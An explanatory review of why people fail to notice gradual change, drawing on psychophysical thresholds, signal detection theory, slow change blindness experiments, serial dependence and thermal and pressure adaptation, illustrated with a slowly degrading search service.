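# Perceptual limits on detecting gradual change

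## What does it take to notice a gradual change?

Change detection, in psychology, means noticing that something has changed. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities to what people perceive, has measured since the nineteenth century how large a difference must be before people notice it. Drift, a change in one direction that proceeds continuously or in many small steps, can be especially hard to notice because a quantity can move a long way without any single step being large enough to detect. This matters to people who supervise machines for months, and to people who oversee a system that optimizes a proxy (the measured objective that stands in for everything its owners care about) while something they value but the proxy omits gradually declines.

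In a hypothetical but ordinary case, someone uses the same search service every day. In January, a page of results loads in 1 second, and the first result is useless in 5 searches out of 100. Every week, the page takes 5 milliseconds longer and the results get very slightly worse. A year later, the page takes 1.26 seconds, about a quarter longer, and the first result is useless in 10 searches out of 100, twice as many as before. What would the user have needed in order to notice?

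To notice that a search service is getting 5 milliseconds slower each week, a user needs the slowdown to stand out from the ordinary variation in loading times, which can easily exceed 5 milliseconds from one search to the next. The user also needs a remembered or recorded earlier state to compare with the present one, and the choice of earlier state matters a lot. The service is only ever 5 milliseconds slower than it was the week before, but by the end of the year it is 260 milliseconds slower than it was in January.

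The person also has to attend to the right place. A sudden visible change produces motion signals that draw the eye automatically. Rensink explains in his encyclopedia entry *Change Detection* that a change spread over several seconds is too slow to trigger the visual system's motion detectors, so nothing guides attention to it. This leads to slow change blindness, the failure to notice a large visible change because it happens gradually. Finally, the person has to decide that the evidence is good enough to report a change.

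Each of these can fail while the others work. A user who times the service with a stopwatch but has no record from January has a good signal and nothing to compare it with. Another might log loading times carefully and never check the quality of the results. A third might suspect a slowdown, blame the home router and not report it. The company that runs the service receives no complaint in any of these cases and cannot tell them apart. The comparison itself also has steps that can fail separately. Rensink's entry divides it, at least conceptually, into loading information into memory, giving it a coherent form, holding it across a gap, comparing it with the new view, and then clearing the memory and moving to the next item. People can see only three or four items change at a time.

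### How large the change has to be

The detection threshold is the size of change that an observer reports a set fraction of the time, often half. If researchers slow a page by various amounts, and a user reports a 100-millisecond slowdown half the time, the user's threshold is 100 milliseconds.

Thresholds usually grow with the starting level. The Weber fraction is the smallest noticeable change divided by the starting level. For the user above, it is 100 milliseconds out of 1,000, or 10%. If the fraction holds, a page that starts at 2 seconds has to slow by 200 milliseconds for the user to notice equally often. *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* gives the general form as ΔI(p) = k · I, where I is the starting level, k is the Weber fraction and ΔI(p) is the change that people identify correctly with probability p. A Weber fraction is incomplete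 without its probability, because the fraction for 90% detection is larger than the fraction for 50% detection in the same person.

The measured threshold also depends on how researchers fit the data. In *A review of human sensory dynamics*, Nash, Cole and Bigler (2016) reanalysed another team's measurements of the smallest turn of a steering wheel that people notice. That team had forced the fitted line through zero and reported a Weber fraction of 14%. Nash and colleagues let the line start above zero and got a better fit, with a threshold of 0.006 radians plus 9.6% of the starting angle. Their review also covers experiments in which thresholds were around 1.6 times larger for people actively controlling a motion than for people who sat still and concentrated on it. People busy with other tasks therefore probably need a larger change than the thresholds measured in a laboratory.

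The threshold is a single point on a curve, the psychometric function, which relates the size of a change to the probability that the observer reports it. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, write it as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − λ − γ) · S(x)

where x is the size of the change and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two numbers fix the position and spread of S: the threshold, at which S reaches 0.5, and the width, which is the distance between the points where S equals 0.05 and 0.95. The guess rate γ is how often the observer reports a change when there is next to nothing to perceive. The lapse rate λ is how often the observer misses even an enormous change, because of a blink or a wandering mind.

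Suppose the user of the search service has a threshold of 100 milliseconds, a width of 120 milliseconds, and guess and lapse rates of 5% each. With a logistic curve for S, and with January's loading time as the reference, the function gives these values:

| Weeks since January | Slowdown | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ms | 5.7% |
| 1 | 5 ms | 5.8% |
| 8 | 40 ms | 9.5% |
| 20 | 100 ms | 50% |
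| 32 | 160 ms | 90.5% |
| 52 | 260 ms | 95% |

A user who compares each week only with the week before has the same 5.8% chance of reporting a slowdown every week of the year. That comes to about three reports a year, roughly as many as the user would make if the service had not slowed at all.

In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tie each feature of the curve to a cause. The amount of evidence the observer requires shifts the curve left or right. The observer's ability to tell change from no change determines how steeply it rises. Lapses set its ceiling, and guesses set its floor.

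### Signal detection theory

A user may report only half of 100-millisecond slowdowns because they are hard to feel, or because that user dislikes complaining. The detection threshold reflects both influences, and signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates them. The theory applies whenever someone has to distinguish two states of the world using noisy evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list jury decisions, industrial inspection and information retrieval among its uses.

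Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with two weights of 20 and 18 grams. Over many liftings, random variation in the nervous system will occasionally make the lighter one feel heavier, so a person who then calls it heavier is reporting what they felt rather than guessing.

The same is true of loading times. A page that has not slowed will sometimes feel slow, partly because the connection varies (external noise) and partly because the user's sense of duration varies (internal noise). In the theory, the felt slowness of unchanged pages follows a bell curve, and that of slowed pages follows another, shifted toward greater slowness. Where the curves overlap, an impression could have come from either kind of page, and even a careful user can't tell which.

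Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, regardless of how willing they are to report one. Its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the means of the signal and noise curves in units of their standard deviation. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the observer can do no better than chance. At a d′ of 2, they overlap only a little.

The response criterion is how much evidence an observer requires before reporting a change. Reporting a real change is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. When nothing has changed, reporting a change is a false alarm, and not reporting one is a correct rejection.

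In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the "no change" curve has a mean of 0, the "change" curve has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An observer with a criterion of 0.5 has a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. If the observer becomes more cautious and raises the criterion to 1.5, the hit rate drops to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 7%. Moving the criterion always raises or lowers both rates together, so the observer can get more hits and fewer false alarms only if the curves overlap less.

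Researchers work backwards from the two rates. Let z(H) and z(F) be the hit rate and the false alarm rate, each converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where c locates the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means a readiness to report, and a positive c means caution. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

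Wixted works through two people who take a memory test for faces. The same rates serve for two users, A and B, who judge whether pages have slowed:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84% | 98% |
| Misses | 16% | 2% |
| False alarms | 16% | 50% |
| Correct rejections | 84% | 50% |
| Average of hits and correct rejections | 84% | 74% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 0 | −1.0 |

For A, z(H) is 0.99 and z(F) is −0.99. For B, z(H) is 2.05 and z(F) is 0. The difference is about 2 for both, so they perceive equally well and differ only in how readily they report a slowdown. Counting only the slowdowns each user caught would wrongly suggest that B has sharper perception, and comparing overall accuracy would wrongly suggest that A does. Which of them is more useful depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how rare real changes are. If 10 pages in 1,000 have slowed, A catches about 8 of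 them and raises 158 false alarms, while B catches nearly all 10 and raises 495.

Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 the president of a radiological society pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This puzzled the profession until it emerged that radiologists disagreed partly because they used different criteria.

Hanover College's *Is There a Threshold?* states that, on this theory, there is no such thing as a threshold. The measured value depends on the observer's criterion as well as their senses. An observer reports a change half the time when the mean of the "change" curve sits exactly on the criterion. Someone who accepts 16% false alarms has a criterion one standard deviation above the "no change" mean, so their 50% threshold is a change worth one standard deviation. Someone with the same senses who accepts only 2% has a threshold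 twice as large. Thresholds are still a handy summary, but they describe a person with a particular criterion on a particular day.

A falling hit rate is ambiguous because it can reflect either lower sensitivity or a more cautious criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this argument about the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. Lower sensitivity raises false alarms, whereas a more cautious criterion reduces them, so the change in false alarms can distinguish the two. If there were hardly any false alarms at the start, they can't fall much further, and the two explanations become indistinguishable.

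The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and a plain yes-or-no test cannot show whether the widths are equal. Lapses and guesses also violate these assumptions, as Gyles and colleagues point out. A forced choice avoids part of the problem because the user has no criterion to set. The user sees a page at January's speed and a page at today's, in random order, and says which was slower.

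### Seeing a change, remembering a past, inferring a rate

People use the word "notice" for at least three different tasks, and evidence about one of them may not carry over to another.

One task is to see a change while it happens, as when a cloud visibly drifts across the sky. Rensink (2002), in *Change Detection*, calls this the detection of dynamic change. Laboratory studies of gradual visual change mostly concern this task. Their transitions last several seconds, and Rensink notes that they must be fast enough to see easily once the viewer has found the right spot. A search service that slows by 5 milliseconds a week changes too gradually for anyone to see it happening.

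An observer can also notice a change by comparing the present with a remembered past. Rensink uses the term completed change for cases where the observer registers that something has changed at some point without any impression of having seen it happen. The observer has to retrieve a property from memory, compare it with what is visible now, and take the two to be the same thing at different times. *Change Blindness* suggests that detecting dynamic change relies on attention, while detecting completed change relies on a longer-term visual memory, so someone can be good at one and poor at the other. The task becomes easier if the user puts a saved copy of January's page beside today's, because spotting a difference between two things in view does not require remembering either.

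The third task is to infer from noisy outcomes that a rate has changed, as when a growing share of search results is useless. A single page can feel slow, but no one can tell from a single failed search whether the failure rate is 5% or 10%. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* includes tasks with both kinds of evidence. In one, people track a hidden position on a line from readings that scatter around it with a standard deviation of a thirtieth of the line's length, so one reading gives a fair idea of the position. In the other, they track a hidden probability from observations that are each either yellow or blue.

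In this third task, even a user who sees and remembers every failure correctly is left with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the user decides to complain after two or more failures in 20 searches. At the old failure rate of 5%, that happens 26% of the time by chance (the false alarm rate). At the new rate of 10%, it happens 61% of the time (the hit rate). Together, these rates give a d′ of only about 0.9. Both failure rates often produce the same number of failures in 20 searches, and only more searches will reduce this overlap.

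More searches help only if the user weighs them properly. When a rate is stable, the best estimate gives every past outcome equal weight. *Timescales of Evidence Evaluation for Decision Making and Associated Confidence Judgments* points out that this can reduce sensitivity when the task is to detect a change, because it blends the old state with the new. If the user has made 200 searches at a 5% failure rate and then 20 at 10%, the expected average is about 5.5%, which is hard to tell from 5%. To notice the change, the user has to judge recent outcomes separately from old ones, but when the rate drifts slowly, no particular week separates the two.

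## Why do people miss large changes that happen slowly in front of them?

People can miss a large change that happens in plain view, even when they are searching for it. Psychologists call this change blindness and first studied it with sudden changes. A sudden change normally produces a flicker that draws the eye. If something hides that flicker, the viewer has to check the scene piece by piece.

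In *To See or Not to See* (1997), Rensink, O'Regan and Clark alternated a photograph with an altered copy and hid the flicker of the change by showing a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds between the two. The cycle ran until the viewer found the difference or a minute had passed. The alterations were large, such as a prominent object vanishing, turning from blue to red or jumping a few degrees to one side. Viewers found the change in 0.9 seconds on average without the grey screen. With it, they took an average of 4.7 seconds if the change affected something people tend to mention when describing the scene, and 10.9 seconds if it affected something people leave out. For some images, they needed more than 50 seconds to find a change that was obvious once they had seen it.

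The grey screen did not make the objects hard to see. Viewers found the change much faster when the researchers named the changing object in advance, but giving them longer to take in each image barely helped. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people see an object change only while focusing their attention on it, and that without a flicker to guide them, they look first at whatever interests them.

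Everyday interruptions have the same effect. *The hazards of perception* describes an experiment in which a stranger started conversations with pedestrians. During each conversation, workmen carried a door between the two people, and a different person took the stranger's place behind it. Only half of the pedestrians noticed.

### Changes that take twelve seconds

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, removed the interruption and slowed the change down. In each 12-second film, one photograph dissolved into another in 144 small steps. An object faded in or out in one experiment and changed colour in another. Participants knew what kind of change to expect and searched for it throughout. At the end they clicked where they thought it had happened, and a click within about a centimetre counted as correct.

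Other groups saw the same pairs of photographs, either separated by a quarter-second blank screen or switched instantly. Another group saw only one photograph from each pair and guessed what might change. The table shows the share of changes that each group located correctly.

| | Gradual, over 12 seconds | Across a blank screen | Instantaneous | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 64% | 57% | 97% | 16% |
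| Object changes colour | 31% | 41% | 92% | 20% |

Each group had only 9 to 13 people. The difference between 64% and 57% could easily be due to chance, and the difference between 31% and 41% only just passes the usual test for statistical significance. The gap between gradual and instantaneous changes is much too large to be due to chance.

Gradual object changes were probably easier to find than gradual colour changes because a half-faded chimney looks wrong in a photograph, while every intermediate shade of a colour change looks natural. The colour results are therefore the better guide to whether people will notice a declining service, which also looks normal at every stage.

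These scores include lucky clicks. If the people who saw nothing guessed as well as the guessing group, then

share of changes seen = (correct clicks − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate)

For gradual colour changes, this correction gives (0.31 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 14%. It gives 26% for colour changes across a blank screen and 57% for gradual object changes.

A cautious response criterion cannot explain such low scores, because every film contained a change and everyone had to click somewhere.

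The physical size of the change did not predict whether people found it. The changed regions ranged from less than 1% of the picture to about 12%, and the correlation between size and detection in the gradual films was 0.16 for objects and −0.02 for colours. The amounts by which contrast and colour changed did not predict detection of gradual changes either. This seems to contradict the psychometric function, on which larger changes are easier to report. But a psychometric function describes someone who is already attending to the quantity that changes. Nearly all of the changes in these films were well above threshold for anyone looking at the right spot, and what varied was whether people looked there. A change that people often found in its gradual form also tended to be one that people found across a blank screen, which fits this reading. (For colours, part of that agreement may come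 from guessing, since people also found the easily guessed changes more often.)

In a pilot study of gradual colour changes, one participant realised partway through that the changes were not catching her attention. She began to memorise the colours at the start of each film, close her eyes, and open them at the end to compare the last frame with the first. Simons and colleagues suggest that other participants did not memorise anything because they assumed that a visible change would draw their eye. People who expected a blank screen knew that they would have to rely on memory, which might be why they did better on colours. The researchers call this idea speculative, and they did not test the eye-closing strategy on anyone else.

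### Faces and large central objects

People can miss gradual changes even in things that matter to them, such as faces. In *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006) showed participants photographs of three actors in which either one actor's expression or the colour of an object changed. When other people described the photographs, they mostly talked about the faces. Participants found 81% to 85% of the changes when they were sudden. When an expression changed over 12 seconds, only 15% of participants noticed it on a single trial, even though they had seen an example of a gradual change and been told to search for one. Detection was about three times as high when the change happened across a blank screen.

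Participants did even worse on the colours, so the importance of faces helped a little. David and colleagues discarded every correct click that the participant called a guess, so the 15% needs no further correction for guessing. Detection tended to rise over the eight trials, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, made the changing object large and put it in the middle of the picture. In a 20-second cartoon, a car, a house or a floor changed colour over 16 seconds. Most of their cartoons also included one to three quick changes, each lasting a second, such as a rocket tilting the other way. This let the researchers ask about "any changes" without hinting at a slow one. Their results were:

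| Test | Slow colour changes reported | Quick changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| One video each, 923 people | 12% | 44% |
| Five videos each, 82 people | 0.7% | 58% |
| Five videos each, with a mark to look at first and last, 50 people | 0.4% | 53% |
| Three videos each with no quick changes, 58 people | 2.3% | none shown |

Responses to the quick changes show that most participants were taking the task seriously. The quick changes do not seem to have distracted them from the slow ones, because people missed nearly all of the slow changes even when there was nothing else to find. The colours were also different enough to tell apart. Nearly 80% of a new group reported a change from yellow to orange when it took one second, in three pictures where nobody had reported the same change when it was slow.

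The figures below 1% overstate the effect, since the researchers built that test from videos in which no viewer had noticed the change in the first test. The 12% is more representative, but it averages quite different results. Hardly anyone reported a change from yellow to orange, while about a quarter of viewers reported a change from blue to yellow. Colours further apart changed faster, because every change took 16 seconds. They could also pass through a shade with its own name. For example, people who noticed purple turning into orange often mentioned pink.

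Participants in these tests described changes in their own words, so their response criterion matters here, unlike with Simons's clicks. In a later experiment, the same researchers showed 308 people similar videos in which the colour stayed the same, and none reported a colour change. This false alarm rate of zero suggests that people describe a change only when they are fairly sure of it. Some of those who reported nothing may have had a vague impression that they did not mention.

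### What viewers keep in memory

Viewers may miss changes in the photographs because they look in the wrong place. That explanation works much less well for a car that fills the middle of the screen, and researchers have proposed several others. The viewer may store nothing about the earlier scene, keep only a first impression, or store both scenes and never compare them. The new scene may also overwrite the old one in memory, or the two may blend. These explanations grew out of experiments with a "before" picture and an "after" picture, whereas a slow change has hundreds of pictures and no clear point at which "before" ends.

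Laloyaux, Devue and colleagues (2007), in *Undetected changes in visible stimuli influence subsequent decisions*, asked what people remember of a slow change they have missed. They told 49 students to memorise the faces in eight scenes, each shown for 12 seconds, and did not mention that an expression would change in four of the scenes. They analysed only the 35 students who said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual.

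After each scene, the students picked the face they had just seen from five versions, ranging from the first expression to the last. For the changing faces, they tended to pick later versions, most often the one from three-quarters of the way through. If they had stored nothing about these faces, they would have picked all five versions equally often. They were also less confident about the changing faces than about the static ones. They had evidently taken in some of the change and blamed their uncertainty on their own memory.

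The evidence for this is modest. The students chose the three-quarters face reliably more often than the starting face, but not than any of the other three. A reviewer pointed out that guessing, combined with better memory for the last thing seen, would produce the same pattern, and Laloyaux and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out.

Hollingworth and Henderson proposed in 2004 that the brain ignores small mismatches between successive glimpses of a scene. The eyes and head move constantly, so two glimpses never match exactly, and treating every mismatch as a change in the world would produce constant false alarms. On this account, people miss a slow change because each step is small enough to be ignored. Hollingworth and Henderson had rotated a scene one degree at a time, with a brief blank between steps, and half of their viewers had still noticed nothing after 48 degrees.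 But when the scene jumped back to its original angle after 20 or 30 unnoticed degrees, most viewers saw the jump clearly. Their memory of the scene may have shifted as it rotated, a possibility that a later section discusses.

In *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (2024), Frey, Koenig and colleagues tested memory more directly, using their videos of large objects changing colour. As soon as a video ended, a cover briefly hid the object. Then a test picture appeared, and the viewer said whether the object was the same colour as just before the cover. Some viewers saw a plain grey cover, which leaves the brief visual trace of the last image intact. Others saw a busy cartoon, which erases that trace and leaves only longer-lasting memory.

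After the grey cover, people said "same" more often when the test picture showed the final colour than the starting colour. After the cartoon, they accepted the two colours about equally often. They accepted a very different colour much less often, so they were not just guessing. In another experiment, the object kept one colour throughout, and after the cartoon people were about as likely to accept a neighbouring colour that had never appeared as the real one.

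So viewers seem to have a precise memory of the colour that fades within a moment, before the colour has shifted much, and a vaguer one that lasts. The lasting memory holds something like "yellowish or orange", which fits both the start and the end of the film. Even a viewer who carefully compared it with the screen might find no difference, which would explain the blindness without any failure to compare.

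The researchers predict that if vague memory is the problem, people should notice a slow change between two colours that even vague memory can tell apart, such as blue and orange. If people miss that change too, the more likely cause is a failure to compare the earlier and later colours. In the earlier validation experiments, about three-quarters of viewers missed a slow change from blue to yellow, which counts against vague memory as the whole explanation. Either those viewers did not compare the colours, or their lasting memory had shifted during the change and no longer held any blue.

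### Serial dependence

These explanations all assume that viewers see the present correctly but are wrong about the past. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, argue that viewers also misperceive the present. In serial dependence, recent perception biases present perception, making the present look more like the recent past. A couch that is gradually changing colour would always look partly as it did a few seconds earlier, so each moment would seem to differ less from the one before, and the couch would appear to stay the same.

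Online participants watched a cartoon couch in a living room, knowing that they would have to report its colour but not that the colour could change. The colour moved around a 360-degree colour wheel at 1.5 degrees per second and stopped at a random moment, after at most 40 seconds (60 degrees). The participant then picked the couch's colour from the wheel. Each person did this only once, so nobody could learn to expect a change. The researchers worked out how perception changed over time by combining responses from about 200 people, for whom the colour had stopped at different points.

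In Experiment 1A the couch disappeared before the question was asked, but in Experiment 2 it stayed on the screen during the question "What is the color of THIS couch?" and vanished only when the colour wheel appeared. The explanations predict that the reported colour will trail the actual one by different amounts. The upper half of this table shows those predictions, and the lower half comes from the lines that Frey and Whitney fitted to their data.

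| Degrees by which the report trails the actual colour | After 10 s (15° of change) | After 20 s (30°) | After 30 s (45°) | After 40 s (60°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicted:* perception keeps up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Predicted:* fixed lag, for example 10 seconds | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| *Predicted:* average of everything seen | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |
| *Predicted:* first impression only | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
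| *Observed:* Experiment 1A, couch gone | 9 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| *Observed:* Experiment 2, couch still visible | 10 | 20 | 30 | 39 |
| *Observed:* Experiment 3, couch replaced by boat | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

People's reports fell further behind as the change went on. By the end, according to Frey and Whitney, people were reporting the couch roughly as it had looked 13 seconds earlier in Experiment 1A and 27 seconds earlier in Experiment 2. This growing lag rules out both perfect updating and a fixed lag, at least within 40 seconds, though a lag that builds up for a minute and then levels off would look the same over this range.

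Averaging also predicts a growing gap, so finding one does not rule averaging out. Frey and Whitney reject averaging because people in Experiment 2 were asked about the couch on the screen at that moment. The size of the gap supports them, since people lagged further behind than they would have by averaging everything they had seen.

Of the 198 people in Experiment 2, 155 (78%) said they had noticed no change in the couch's colour. However long they had watched, they reported a colour close to the starting one. The 43 who had noticed the change also reported a colour from too early in the sequence, but their error did not reliably grow with viewing time. A larger bias was therefore associated with missing the change, but these results don't show which caused which. A strong bias towards earlier colours could hide the change, but someone who had missed it for any other reason would also tend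 to report the old colour.

Experiment 3 tested whether serial dependence is responsible. Earlier work had found that it is weaker between different objects, so the researchers replaced the couch with a boat for the last three seconds and gave the boat exactly the colour that the couch would have had. The bias shrank from an average of 18 degrees to 6, which is still more than chance would produce, and it no longer grew reliably with the length of the film. Even among people who said that they had missed the couch's change, the bias in reporting the boat's colour did not grow with the film's length. People could therefore see the current colour well enough, but they had trouble applying it to a familiar object.

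This is good evidence against a general habit of answering with old colours, but weaker evidence that people saw the couch in the wrong colour. Someone who glanced at the couch early on, thought "purple" and later repeated that answer would also be biased about the couch and accurate about the boat. Frey and Whitney reply that people knew they would have to report the colour and chose it quite precisely, which suggests that they kept paying attention. They concede that memory may play some part even in Experiment 2, since people made their choice after the couch had disappeared.

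The share of people who said they had noticed the couch changing colour rose to 53% in Experiment 3. Frey and Whitney suspect that some of them meant the switch from couch to boat. They also suggest that the boat, seen in its true colour, may have clashed with the outdated colour people had been seeing on the couch. In that case, the clash would have revealed the couch's change.

Knowing that the couch could change colour did not eliminate the bias. In a laboratory version of the experiment, 12 people who were well aware of this did nearly 200 trials each, and their reports still lagged further behind the couch's actual colour the longer they watched. The average error was 3 degrees, compared with 14 online, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the versions measured colour differently and the couch changed more slowly in the laboratory.

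Frey and Whitney also suggest that attending to the couch causes people to miss the change, since other studies have found that attention strengthens serial dependence. This seems to conflict with Rensink's conclusion that people need attention to see a change at all. Both could be true if attention is necessary for seeing a change but not enough when the change is slow. However, Frey and Whitney did not vary the amount of attention, so their suggestion remains untested. They appropriately conclude only that serial dependence may be one route to slow change blindness. It is not needed to explain why people missed changes in the photographs where they never looked at the right spot.

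### People expect to notice

Most people don't realize they are this poor at detecting changes. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports the best-known demonstration, published by Levin and colleagues in 2000. Levin's team described changes that only 11% of participants had noticed in earlier experiments, and asked people whether they would have noticed them. On average, 83% said they would. People were just as optimistic when the two views were more than an hour apart, even though no one could then rely on a flicker to reveal the change.

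In a later study, Levin's group asked people to explain their predictions, and fewer than 15% mentioned memory as important. Some said that the change would "just pop out". Simons and colleagues suspected that their own participants assumed the same. This assumption is roughly true of sudden, uninterrupted changes, but people seem to apply it to all other changes too.

Beck and colleagues found that people also underestimate how much it helps to be looking for a change. They showed scenes of 4 to 11 objects and swapped one object during a brief blank. Some participants knew a change was coming, while others were searching for a pair of glasses and learned about the change only afterwards. Those who had been warned did better, especially in crowded scenes. Yet people who predicted the results expected no difference. Predictions improved only when the researchers explained how the tasks differed.

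All of these predictions concerned sudden changes across an interruption, but the boat experiment offers some indirect evidence about slow ones. When Frey and Whitney asked people how sure they were about whether the couch had changed colour, most were highly confident, and those who had missed the change were about as confident as those who had noticed it.

This overconfidence gives people less reason to keep records for later comparison. Someone who expects to notice a search service getting worse, for example, has no reason to save a page of its results. The participant who closed her eyes was wiser to distrust her perception. Because people overestimate what they would notice, an absence of complaints is weak evidence that a service has not declined, even if its users sincerely say that they would have noticed.

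### From seconds to months

The search service in the earlier example declines over a year, while the longest film here lasted 40 seconds, but some of the findings should still apply. Users have no flicker to guide them, so they need another prompt to look, such as a routine check. A larger decline will not by itself draw their attention. Viewers found at least 92% of Simons's changes when one picture instantly replaced the other, which supports keeping a page from January to compare with today's.

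The detection rates do not carry over to users of a search service. Figures like 14% or 31% come from a particular set of photographs, a 12-second change and people who were looking for it. A search user is usually thinking about something else, which should make detection worse. But that user also has a whole year to become suspicious, can compare notes with colleagues, and may eventually face a change so large that the present state conflicts with even a vague memory of January. Frey's cartoons never changed nearly that much.

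Findings on serial dependence are particularly hard to extend to changes that take months. In the couch experiments, colours from roughly 20 seconds earlier influenced what people reported, but someone who uses the service once a day has hours of other experience between searches. Frey and Whitney cannot tell from their data whether elapsed time, the size of the difference or the speed of the change limits this influence, so their results are not evidence that last month's loading times affect how fast a page feels today. If people do carry an outdated impression of a service for months, longer-lasting memory is the more likely cause, but these experiments tested such memory only for pictures and only seconds after the film had ended.

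Gaps between uses might even help people notice a decline. Simons's participants found more colour changes across a blank screen than in a continuous film, and Hollingworth and Henderson's viewers noticed at once when the scene jumped back to its old angle. Someone who returns to a service after a long holiday, or who briefly gets the old version back, may likewise notice a decline that daily users have missed. This is a guess based on films lasting seconds, and it assumes the returning user still remembers how the service used to be.

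The experiments also provide little evidence about how speed itself affects detection. Most compared a change lasting 12 or 16 seconds with one lasting a second or less, without testing a range of speeds in between. People might miss slow changes only because nothing guides their attention to them. Or a slow change might produce a weaker sensory signal, so that even a person looking directly at it would need a larger change to perceive it.

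## Is a slower change harder to sense than a faster one of the same size?

The size of a gradual change is how far the quantity has moved, and its rate is how fast the quantity is moving. If the search service in the earlier example had slowed by 260 milliseconds overnight instead of over a year, the change would have been the same size but its rate would have been hundreds of times higher.

Many sense organs respond strongly while a stimulus is changing and then less and less if it stays constant. This decline, called sensory adaptation, is why a shower feels less warm a minute after you step in. During a slow change, such an organ adapts to each small increase almost as fast as the next one arrives, so its response stays weak.

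### Skin temperature

The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold. Karmakar, Kesh and Muniyandi (2023), in *Thermal illusions for thermal displays*, explain that both fire steadily at normal skin temperatures without causing a noticeable sensation. Warming makes the warm receptors fire in a burst and silences the cold ones, and cooling does the reverse.

*Thermal touch* (Jones, 2009) reports that people can detect a rise of 0.20 °C or a fall of 0.11 °C at the base of the thumb. But if the skin warms or cools by less than 0.5 °C a minute, a person can miss a change of 4 to 5 °C, at least twenty times as large. This holds only while the skin stays between 30 and 36 °C, where people normally feel neither warm nor cool. At 6 °C a minute, people detect small changes, and faster rates do not lower the threshold further.

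Much of this evidence comes from experiments that Kenshalo and colleagues ran in the 1960s with very few people. The curve relating threshold to rate is based on three subjects, according to the handbook chapter *Thermal Sensibility*. In a related experiment, four people controlled the temperature of a plate on their forearm and tried to keep it just noticeably warm or cool. The sensation kept fading, so they had to keep moving the temperature further from its starting point. According to Jones, the forearm takes about 25 minutes to adapt completely to temperatures between 28 and 37.5 °C.

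A simple model shows why there can be a rate below which people notice nothing. Let s be the skin temperature and a the temperature to which the skin has adapted. Suppose that people feel the gap between them, and that a moves towards s at a speed proportional to that gap:

da/dt = (s − a) / τ

where τ is the adaptation time. If the skin starts out fully adapted and then warms at a steady rate v, the gap after time t is

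s − a = vτ · (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The gap grows at first but never exceeds vτ. Someone with a threshold of θ therefore notices the warming only if vτ is greater than θ. With a threshold of 0.2 °C, an adaptation time of 24 seconds reproduces Jones's critical rate of 0.5 °C a minute. It also roughly fits Jones's separate figure of about 60 seconds for the skin to adapt to a change of 1 °C. The model then gives these values:

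| Warming rate | Total warming when the person notices | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 °C a minute | never notices | – |
| 0.6 °C a minute | 0.43 °C | 43 s |
| 1 °C a minute | 0.28 °C | 17 s |
| 6 °C a minute | 0.21 °C | 2 s |
| 60 °C a minute | 0.20 °C | 0.2 s |

Real observers are noisy, so their detection would fall off more gradually than the model predicts. The model also leaves out the receptors' response to temperature itself, which keeps people feeling warm above 36 °C even when the temperature is steady. Pain is another exception. *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* reports that the threshold for warmth, unlike the threshold for pain, depends strongly on the skin's starting temperature.

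Adaptation also changes which temperatures feel neutral. Filingeri, Zhang and Arens (2017), in *Characteristics of the local cutaneous sensory thermoneutral zone*, held a small probe against the palms of ten people at 26, 31 or 36 °C. After several minutes, they began changing its temperature by up to 3 °C and asking whether it felt warm or cold. The range that felt neither warm nor cold was only 1.0 to 1.3 °C wide, and it shifted with the starting temperature, between 27.5 and 34.9 °C. A probe at 31 °C should therefore feel warm to a hand adapted to 26 °C and cold to one adapted to 36 °C.

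### When slower changes seem easier to detect

An old experiment on pressure complicates the picture. At Yale between 1895 and 1897, Seashore, in *Influence of the Rate of Change upon the Perception of Differences*, rested a 5-gram weight on the index fingers of 13 people and increased the pressure at five different rates. They kept their eyes closed and said "up" as soon as they were sure that the pressure had risen. The averages were:

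| Rate of increase | Increase when the person said "up" | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 g a second | 3.2 g | 17.7 s |
| 1.10 g a second | 6.5 g | 5.9 s |
| 2.85 g a second | 9.4 g | 3.3 s |
| 4.83 g a second | 10.6 g | 2.2 s |
| 6.63 g a second | 12.1 g | 1.8 s |

People reported the slowest increase after the smallest change in pressure, though they took the longest to do so. But 0.18 grams a second was about the slowest rate they could detect reliably. In preliminary trials with slower rates, people did not notice the increase, even when it reached four to six times the original pressure. Some lost the feeling of pressure entirely. Seashore concluded that an instantaneous change is generally easier to detect than any gradual one, and that a gradual change can be too slow for anyone to perceive. He thought the effect of rate between those extremes depends on the conditions.

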